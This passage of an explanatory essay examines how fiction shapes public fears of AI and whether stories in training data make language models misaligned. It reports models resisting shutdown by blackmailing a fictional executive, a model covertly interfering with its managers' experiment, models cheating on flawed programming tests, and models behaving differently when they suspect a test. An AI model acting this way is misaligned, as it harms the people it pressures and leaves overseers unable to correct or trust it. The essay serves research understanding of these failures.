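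People who already fear psychiatric patients might find such a story more absorbing, so the belief could cause the absorption rather than result from it. Green and Brock therefore gave some readers instructions meant to prevent absorption, and the story persuaded those readers less. This is good evidence that a single invented case can change what people think about a whole group. *The Terminator* could do the same for AI, but the experiment measured beliefs straight after reading, and most adults saw the film years ago. Preliminary results from a study of a film on another subject suggested that some effects on viewers' empathy lasted at least three months. But the German broadcaster DW also quotes a researcher who warns that it is hard to separate one film's influence from that of all the others a person has seen.

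Surveys about AI films also leave cause and effect unclear. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Those who thought that films, television and games portray AI realistically were more likely to picture it as an apocalyptic robot or a romantic partner than as a threat to jobs or a means of surveillance. The films may have taught them this, or people who already expect a robot apocalypse may find *The Terminator* realistic.

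Fiction can also change what people consider justified, without changing what they expect to happen. In three experiments reported in *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to support radical and even violent political action. A film like *Terminator 2*, in which the heroes blow up a computer company, might affect viewers' judgements in the same way even if they never come to expect a robot war.

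### Headlines, talks and personalised stories

Newer experiments have tested beliefs about AI risk directly, though with news, talks and essays instead of films. The largest study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. It describes three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

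The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, as if about a quarter of participants had moved up one point and the rest hadn't changed. People remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Those who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower in the second experiment, but not in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four could have passed the usual 5% significance test by chance.

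A text's claims seem to affect readers' views of AI more than its vocabulary does. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in humanlike terms had a negligible immediate effect, while reading about its risks did change people's views. This fits the failure of the "killer robots" label. At a public event at Harvard, the audience heard a talk about extinction risk and a two-sided conversation, and their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend, though, and the effect of a persuasive talk may fade by the following week.

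People may feel closer to a danger without changing their minds about what to do. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write personalised what-if stories about satellites or science funding. The stories made the risks feel closer but affected attitudes less reliably. The link between closeness and attitudes was about 50% stronger for satellites, which had received far less news coverage than science funding, perhaps because people's opinions about them were less settled. If the same is true of AI, *The Terminator* probably had its greatest effect in the 1980s, when few people had any opinion about AI and no experiments of this kind were under way to measure it.

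### Whose hopes and fears

*The Terminator* fits a pattern that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal described in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted about 300 works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They want to be free from work, but fear becoming useless. They want machines that satisfy every desire, but fear that nobody will need other people. They want AI to give them power over their enemies, but fear that it will turn on them. Skynet fits the last pair, since the military built it to win wars.

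These categories show which ideas recur in the works Cave and Dihal collected, not how probable those ideas are. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects that such broad groups lose the history and culture behind each story, and that the collection mixes fiction with non-fiction. The collection also came mostly from the English-speaking West. One that began with Japanese comics would give more space to Astro Boy, a robot child, introduced in 1952, who defends people. Cave, Dihal and two colleagues later examined 142 influential films about AI and found that only 8% of the AI scientists in them were women. The most famous films mostly reflect what a few studios chose to make, rather than what humanity expects from AI.

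### Fearing the wrong thing, or nothing at all

The complaint that films misdirect people's fears has some support. In a British survey by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. Someone who expects a robot may overlook a program that decides who gets a loan. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who says stories about superintelligent machines are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make such machines the greatest risk.

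People who do worry about superintelligent machines make a different version of the complaint, applying Bostrom's good-story bias to AI. *Consume fiction wisely*, an online forum post, argues that films such as *Independence Day* lead people to expect a fierce fight with invading aliens, when the aliens could simply throw a rock at the Earth at 1% of the speed of light. Fiction, it argues, makes it just as hard to think clearly about an AI takeover.

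But films do not seem to have made extinction the public's main worry about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were less concerned about it than about bias, misinformation and job losses. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, also report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while messages about work, relationships and mental health raise concern. Films therefore seem more likely to have distorted people's picture of an AI catastrophe than to have convinced them that one is coming.

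The opposite complaint, that the resemblance to films makes people dismiss a serious argument, rests mostly on examples. A commentator in Flux rated the risk of disasters, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", as "low". Hoes described the extinction risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results online. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts her finding but objects to the phrase. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion.

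Such remarks show that people use the comparison to dismiss the argument, but they may have dismissed it already and found the comparison convenient. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same argument, showing only one group a picture of the Terminator with it, and comparing how many people in each group accept it. The test of the "killer robots" label came close to this. If a science-fiction name made a cause look silly, support for a ban should have fallen, and it didn't. Both complaints may also be correct about different people. If the label had made 50 respondents more worried and 50 others more dismissive, average support would not have changed.

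### The case that the fear began in fiction

Literary scholar Teresa Heffernan's main argument is about where the experts got their ideas. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. *Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a country that destroys 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve. Butler wrote in a later preface that he was mocking a "specious misuse of analogy".

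I. J. Good, who had helped Turing break German codes, wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He added that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Good and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. Researchers have since asked how to build a machine to match HAL.

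A film that resembles a researcher's warning does not confirm it, because both may come from the same novel. Heffernan contrasts such warnings with climate science, which rests on decades of measurements. She also argues that fear of rogue machines protects the AI industry. When a company warns that its product may one day rebel, people pay less attention to the resources the product uses and the harm it does now, and they blame the machine instead of its owner.

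Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, also criticizes the people who study human extinction. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but says it cannot supply valid forecasts. Claims about "superintelligence" are hard to test because intelligence has no precise, agreed definition, and there is no earlier case against which to check a prediction. Most scholars in the field are white men at wealthy Western institutions, and technology entrepreneurs fund much of their work. Large AI companies can also gain from the alarm, for example if governments license only the biggest of them to build advanced systems. These incentives could distort the field even if everyone in it is sincere.

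Some of their other claims are weaker. Grba sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument the machine seeks control as a means to its goal, whatever that is. Heffernan calls the fear of AI an unconscious defence against guilt about the environment, which is hard to check. Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against the idea that talk of extinction makes the public forget present harms, though they didn't study where governments and investors put their money. The case for AI risk no longer rests on imagination alone. Engineers have watched real programs pursue misspecified objectives, as the boat-racing program did, though a boat going in circles falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.

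### When the origin of a claim matters

Even if Heffernan's history is entirely right, it doesn't make the claim false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, and the snake is not evidence for or against it. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

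Turing did give reasons. He thought machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. The argument passes Norton's test, because these reasons remain if we delete Butler from the paragraph. But the reasons are weak, because a machine could be immortal and quick-witted and still do as it is told. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine. Critics can ask whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and the answer does not depend on whether Butler was joking.

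The origin of people's beliefs does matter when someone offers those beliefs as evidence. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents' answers deserve some weight if they worked this out from what they know about AI, but if they absorbed it from the same films and from one another, a thousand answers are little better evidence than one.

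Fiction's influence also matters when a step in an argument persuades us only because it feels natural. Many people find it obvious that an intelligent machine would want to survive, and Skynet may be part of the reason. If so, the claim needs separate support, either from an argument like Bostrom's or from tests of whether real systems resist being switched off. Fiction may also explain why this danger received attention before others, much as Yudkowsky's detective singled out Mortimer by drawing his name from a hat. In that case, researchers should look for dangers that films have neglected, but they needn't drop this one.

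The same checks apply to people who think the danger is imaginary. They grew up with films too, and in most of those films the humans win. Their interests are no simpler than those of people who warn about extinction, because a company that sells AI can profit from a reputation for building something frighteningly powerful and also from one for building something safe.

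## Language models trained on stories about AI

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, which include science fiction, plot summaries, reviews and arguments about killer robots. If a model learns how an AI behaves from this text, a story could help bring about the danger it describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, using the example of a sound bank falsely rumoured to be about to fail. The rumour is no evidence about the bank's finances, but customers who believe it withdraw their money, and the bank fails. *The Terminator* could likewise be worthless as a forecast, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and still slightly raise the chance of a machine revolt once a model has learned from it.

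### From a story to an action

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in existing text. Suppose a passage begins "The computer saw that the engineer had come to switch it off, so it", and the computer resists in 70% of similar passages in the training text. A model that predicts well will give resistance a probability of about 70%. This accurately describes the stories, whether or not real computers behave that way.

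Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, by showing it sample conversations and rewarding good answers. This training can't cover every situation the assistant will meet, so in the rest the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Since its instructions describe it as an AI, passages about AIs are an obvious source for its behaviour in those situations. Finally, developers connect the model to tools. With an email account, for example, it can send a threatening email instead of only writing one in a chat window.

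Researchers have tested parts of this account separately. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) found that including fiction in the training text of BERT, a 2018 Google model, significantly affected how it generated characters. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that the documents a model is trained on first can change what it learns from later training. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences alone. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

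Those documents stated their reasons outright, which films about robots seldom do, and the cheese had no bearing on anyone's safety. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical". An experiment on blackmail made self-fulfilling misalignment a public issue.

### Blackmail in an invented office

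In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a new version of its language model. Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. A team led by Aengus Lynch then tried similar scenarios on sixteen models from several companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) retells the best-known one, in which an AI monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. The AI discovers that an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

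In an experiment, several companies' models threatened to expose a man's affair to avoid being shut down. Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a summary Anthropic published a year later. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), quotes some of the reasoning that models wrote before acting. In one variant, the instructions gave the AI the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it could no longer serve them after being shut down, called using the affair "an ethical gray area", and decided to go ahead.

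Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, so the study refutes the claim that a model trained to be helpful would never do so on its own. The models' written reasoning also resembles Bostrom's argument about the paperclip machine, but it doesn't show whether they worked out that reasoning themselves or learned it from training text about many machines that reason this way.

### Whether fiction was to blame

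In a May 2026 statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic attributed the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Headlines turned this into a claim about science fiction, although internet text also includes news, essays and research on AI risk.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail in a test: Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training had left a gap, which the model filled with behaviour learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, as Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also explains, so it included very little practice at behaving well while acting alone in an office. In their account, the model treated the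 test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour it predicted from an AI. They think it most likely learned to make these predictions from science fiction.

Researchers tested whether a model's behavior depends on the name given to the AI, using a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. The incentive to misbehave was the same in each case, so a model that was only calculating how to protect its goal should have behaved the same way under any name. The safety training seems to have become attached to a character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often under that name, and the test doesn't show where the other characters' misbehavior came from.

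Next they tried to change the model's expectations with better stories. They had a language model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's published account of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this fiction significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents, many of them about an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, reduced rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

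This shows that stories can improve a model, but not what caused the misbehaviour. Another method worked at least as well without any stories about AI. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

Training on 10,000 examples of an AI not misbehaving, in scenarios very like the tests, only lowered the rate of misbehavior to 15%. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. A story can supply such reasons by describing what a character is thinking, but so can a page of advice. Silicon Canals rightly points out that Anthropic did not isolate science fiction as the cause. A direct test would be to train a new model without the suspect text.

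### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on different text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of new documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation. In one model's documents the AI gives in, and in the other's it resists. Some of these documents were science fiction passages or film plots, and others were written as news articles, lectures and research papers.

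The team then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One question comes from *AI 2027* and puts the model in the position of Agent-4, which has to decide whether its successor will be loyal to its makers or to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other questions came from a textbook, and no documents were written to match them. These are the percentages of misaligned choices:

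| What the model had read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI makes models more misaligned. Removing that text from the training data eliminated about a third of the misaligned choices on the first set of questions and nearly half on the second. But the filter removed technical articles as well as novels, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from fiction.

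The third row is weaker evidence than the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" suggests. Answering at random would produce the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so a score of 51% doesn't indicate a general preference for misbehaving. The extra documents also had no effect on the textbook questions. Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than documents about bad behaviour. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, and the team didn't have the resources to train several copies to see how much the results varied by chance.

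All four models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that including many examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to remove later.

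In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a team at OpenAI tested the same documents on a much more capable model similar to o4-mini, which the company released in 2025. The team trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through math and programming problems, with rewards for correct answers and no safety training.

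On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but closer together. The order mostly disappeared in seven tests based on conversations. With either kind of document, the model behaved at least as well as it did with neither, and in one test the documents about misbehaving AIs helped more. In tests where the model used tools, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

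If stories in which the AI gives in and stories in which it resists have similar effects, the ending can't be what matters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make good behaviour more prominent for the model. The blackmail test was a partial exception, because the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the version trained on documents about misbehaving ones. That fits Anthropic's explanation, but it is one result out of seven, and another went against it.

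### Rewards and goals

Rewards later in training can also make a model misbehave. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a model with 70 billion parameters a set of 103 programming problems whose automatic tests were wrong. The model could pass only by cheating, and each pass earned a reward. By the end it cheated almost every time. It had also become more willing to do harm outside programming, for example by using blackmail to stop a company from monitoring it, or by framing a colleague. Copies trained on a version of the problems where cheating was impossible did not change in this way. All the copies had been trained on the same novels, so the difference came from the rewards.

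But the rewards alone did not cause the misbehaviour. Other copies, whose instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, cheated just as successfully but scored about as well on the tests of misbehaviour as copies that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think that models already associate cheating with being misaligned, so rewarding one encourages the other. A model could have learned that association from text, in which people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others. An outside team that tried similar instructions on different models found no measurable benefit, so the effect of the instructions may depend on the model.

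It is less clear whether rewards produced the blackmail in Claude Opus 4. Kutasov and colleagues argue that rewards did not, because misbehaviour fell when they trained models further with rewards. But they chose tasks intended to teach harmlessness, which one would expect to reduce misbehaviour, so their results can't show what rewards for programming or office work had done. OpenAI's experiment did reward mathematics and programming, and blackmail was the only conversation test on which behaviour did not improve during training.

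The other rival explanation is ordinary goal-seeking. A model could avoid shutdown for the same reason as the paperclip machine, even if it had never been trained on stories about HAL. The reasoning about American interests looks like goal-seeking, but fictional computers also explain their motives before they do something terrible, so a model imitating them might write the same words. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer. Changing the name is more informative because it affected behaviour without affecting the incentive. That counts against goal-seeking as the only cause, though it could still be part of the cause.

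In Tice and colleagues' study, models trained without text about AI still made misaligned choices 31% of the time. Those choices could come from goal-seeking or from the many books about people who lie to keep their jobs. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a model that is capable enough to handle email but was trained on nothing about AI, and none of these teams has trained one. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) likewise concludes that the influence of storytelling is hard to separate from that of later training.

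### A test that is itself a story

An obvious weakness of the office test is that its designers invented the threat, the deadline and the secret affair mentioned in the inbox. Chekhov advised playwrights that a gun hanging on the wall in the first act should go off later. A system trained to continue text might likewise use the affair simply because the designers put it there. On this view, the experiment is a short story co-written by a machine, and is no better evidence about real AI risk than *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

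In Anthropic's explanation, Kutasov and colleagues concede much of this, since they think the model took the prompt for the start of a drama. But the test's designers wrote only the beginning. Like Conway, they then had to accept the result, and different models gave different results from the same beginning. Real offices also contain affairs and plans to replace software. If a model can't tell a job from a thriller, that is a reason not to give it access to a real email account. Outside any test, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

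The designers still choose the premises as freely as a novelist does. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that they looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios to suit some of the models. This selection effect means that the rates can't be read as frequencies. The experiment measured the 96% blackmail rate among agents in a position like the one at Summit Bridge, but not how often office agents get into such a position. If one agent in a million does, a 96% rate produces about one case of blackmail per million agents. If one in a hundred does, it produces 9,600 cases per million.

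A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the 2025 study, Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious fiction, because in that case it should have used blackmail more often when it noticed the test.

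The newer evidence is less clear. In one of the 2026 scenarios, the AI works at a simulated AI company and has objected to an experiment that its managers insist on running. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, and only one other model did so, in one run. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, while no model outside the Gemini family did so more than twice. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 where it did not. One fewer case of interference in the first group would have made the two rates equal.

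A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Later models may also have been trained on news stories about Kyle Johnson, which have appeared since 2025.

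### More hopeful stories

If dark stories make models worse, people could write more hopeful ones or select them for the training text. The best support for this approach is Anthropic's results, which come mainly from small and medium-sized models whose exact sizes it does not publish. The company has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but alongside many other changes, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the stories.

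Tice and colleagues got poor results when they trained their much smaller models on hopeful fiction. They used 5,219 rewritten public-domain stories, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The stories helped far less than documents about AIs resisting temptation. One reason may be that most of a novel is about other characters, the scenery and the plot. The documents also resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage, although Anthropic's stories helped without resembling its tests. The two studies used different models, stories and tests, so the disagreement could have several causes.

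Another set of 28,872 stories featured a virtuous being with a made-up name. These stories helped when the researchers told the model that it was this being. As with the name Claude, the good behaviour was tied to a particular character. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude believes and then what the model itself believes. An author who invents an admirable AI therefore can't assume that a model playing an assistant will behave like that character.

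Writers of dark stories have less to worry about than the blackmail headlines suggest. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model that scored 9% was trained on all the ordinary web text, including text about HAL, and did much better than the model trained with most of that text removed. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it. A story may need to include temptation to teach a model to resist it, so stories about cheerful robots that are never tempted might achieve very little.

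Hopeful documents can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tasks as a harmless way to expose flaws. The models then spoke well of cheating and defended this view in debate, so anyone who had only asked for their opinions would have thought the documents had worked. But when rewards taught them to cheat, they became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

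Developers also have methods that do not rely on fiction. Li and colleagues combined documents explaining a model's principles with sample conversations, and cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports broad improvements from directly rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations.

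None of these experiments shows that a novelist could change how models behave by writing a more hopeful book. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens in pretraining, as much text as 38,000 novels of 100,000 words. Anthropic got an effect from 14 million tokens, or about 100 such novels, but it trained the model on them separately, after the other text, which only the developer can do.

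## Stories and forecasts compared with what happened

Experiments on training text show how stories affect language models. Whether the people who write such stories can predict the future well is a separate question. The best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century made their predictions long enough ago that we can now check them.

### Three novelists as forecasters

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to answer an objection to long-range forecasts about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, if we don't look only at those who became famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes picking Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for entertaining readers rather than for predicting the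 future correctly. He half remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up the phrase and took the names he found.

He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade their predictions. Its researchers gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for statements about the future. They used no fiction, so the grades cover what the writers said they expected, not the plots they invented. The researchers kept the predictions related to technology and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to.

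These results cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and exclude ambiguous ones. The figures for the economy and culture are the total minus the predictions about what technology could do.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | How it would affect the economy and culture | Hard predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
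| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, writing in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

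Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively, Clarke fairly well and Heinlein badly. The overall gap between Asimov and Heinlein could be luck, since two equally good forecasters making this many predictions would differ by that much about one time in six. But Heinlein got only one of 17 hard predictions right, which is much more difficult to explain by luck.

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. Scientific American found a similar pattern in a separate review of Asimov's 1964 predictions. He expected a worldwide campaign for birth control and large solar power stations in the desert, and the obstacles were mostly political where these predictions failed or came true late. This matters for AI risk because how much harm a machine does depends partly on how companies and governments decide to use it. The comparison is only rough,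 though, because the two kinds of prediction may not have been equally difficult.

### Objections to the grades

The percentages depend on how we count the ambiguous cases, which include near misses. If we count them all as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%.

Many of the predictions were also too vague to grade confidently. Arb marked one as right even though it was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, which no outcome could have made wrong. Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control, and Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was wrong. Most of the predictions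 had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

Even with perfect grading, we would not know whether 44% is good, because easy predictions raise the score. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that nobody would travel in time. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but they are the graders' guesses about what seemed obvious decades earlier. The nearest thing to a comparison is a 2002 assessment of *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The assessment judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate, almost the same as Asimov's and Clarke's results, though the three sets of predictions may not have been equally hard.

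Karnofsky's choice of writers avoids the most obvious selection effect, but perhaps not all of them. Readers may lose interest in an author whose imagined future soon looks silly, and then only fairly good forecasters would stay famous enough for somebody to look up 60 years later.

Karnofsky argues that if novelists' casual guesses were right about half the time, careful modern forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. The record is evidence that people can say something useful about the world 50 years ahead. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the predictions concerned things like rockets, satellites and telephones, and a machine that does its own scientific research would be a much bigger break with the past than any of these.

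These comparisons don't measure how well science fiction predicts the future. Asimov's 1964 article correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars by 2014. But his 1942 story "Runaround" has two men repairing a mine on Mercury in 2015. He may have changed his mind between the two, but he also needed the men on Mercury for the plot. Asimov said he had no gift for prophecy. Big Issue repeats his account of "Everest", a story in which nobody would ever climb the mountain. It was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

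### Asking a language model what HAL should have done

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which also includes "Runaround", compares fictional machines with a real one. The researchers started with a list of 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision. They used a language model to recall those decisions, turn each into a question, and write several other things the machine could have done, some good and some bad. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

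The main results are based on a much smaller set of 51 questions drawn from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, "Runaround", Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one, a spacecraft's computer has killed a member of the crew, and another crew member is outside asking it to open the doors. Three people marked each possible answer as desirable or undesirable, and the researchers kept the 189 answers on which all three agreed. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the same answers.

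The machines in the stories did what the three people wanted only 21.2% of the time. Gemini's answers matched the people's answers 79.4% of the time, compared with about 52% for guessing. When the researchers also gave Gemini a list of rules to apply, which they call a constitution, the match rate rose as high as 95.8%. They conclude that current models are far better aligned with human values than the AIs of science fiction.

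The figure of 21.2% mostly reflects how authors write. Writers choose machines that make bad decisions because those decisions keep the plot going, as when HAL refuses to open the doors, and this set of six works includes three of the most famous examples. A model could therefore beat the score by a wide margin without being safe. The sample is also small, with at most one original decision for each of the 51 questions.

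Because the questions came from a model's memory, some get the stories wrong. In the question about *The Terminator*, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on Earth, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue, fairly, that such errors don't matter for a test of values, but the question is still partly about a motive that isn't in the film. They also admit that many questions begin after the machine has reached a terrible conclusion that a sensible model might never have reached.

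The rules made less difference than the percentages suggest. When Gemini had them, it only had to check whether an answer broke a rule, which is usually easier than judging whether the answer was desirable. Asimov's original Three Laws already scored 91%, and a version that a model had amended once scored 95.8%. Yet a robot that really followed the First Law might have to confine everyone to keep them from harm. The test couldn't reveal this because Gemini used the laws to grade answers somebody else had written, not to choose its own actions.

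### What a model says and what it does

A language model can say, as can anyone who has seen *2001*, that HAL should open the doors. The model gives up nothing by choosing the right answer from a list, whereas an agent at work may have a task it can't finish honestly, tools that let it cheat and hours in which to try. Anthropic's researchers attributed part of Claude's blackmail to this difference, because the model had been trained to behave well almost entirely in ordinary chat.

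The answers also depended heavily on the instructions. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad, its agreement with the three people fell from 79.4% to 23.3%. Adding a set of rules about 309,000 characters long raised it to 92.3%. Gemini could tell good answers from bad ones throughout, since it had to do so to swap them.

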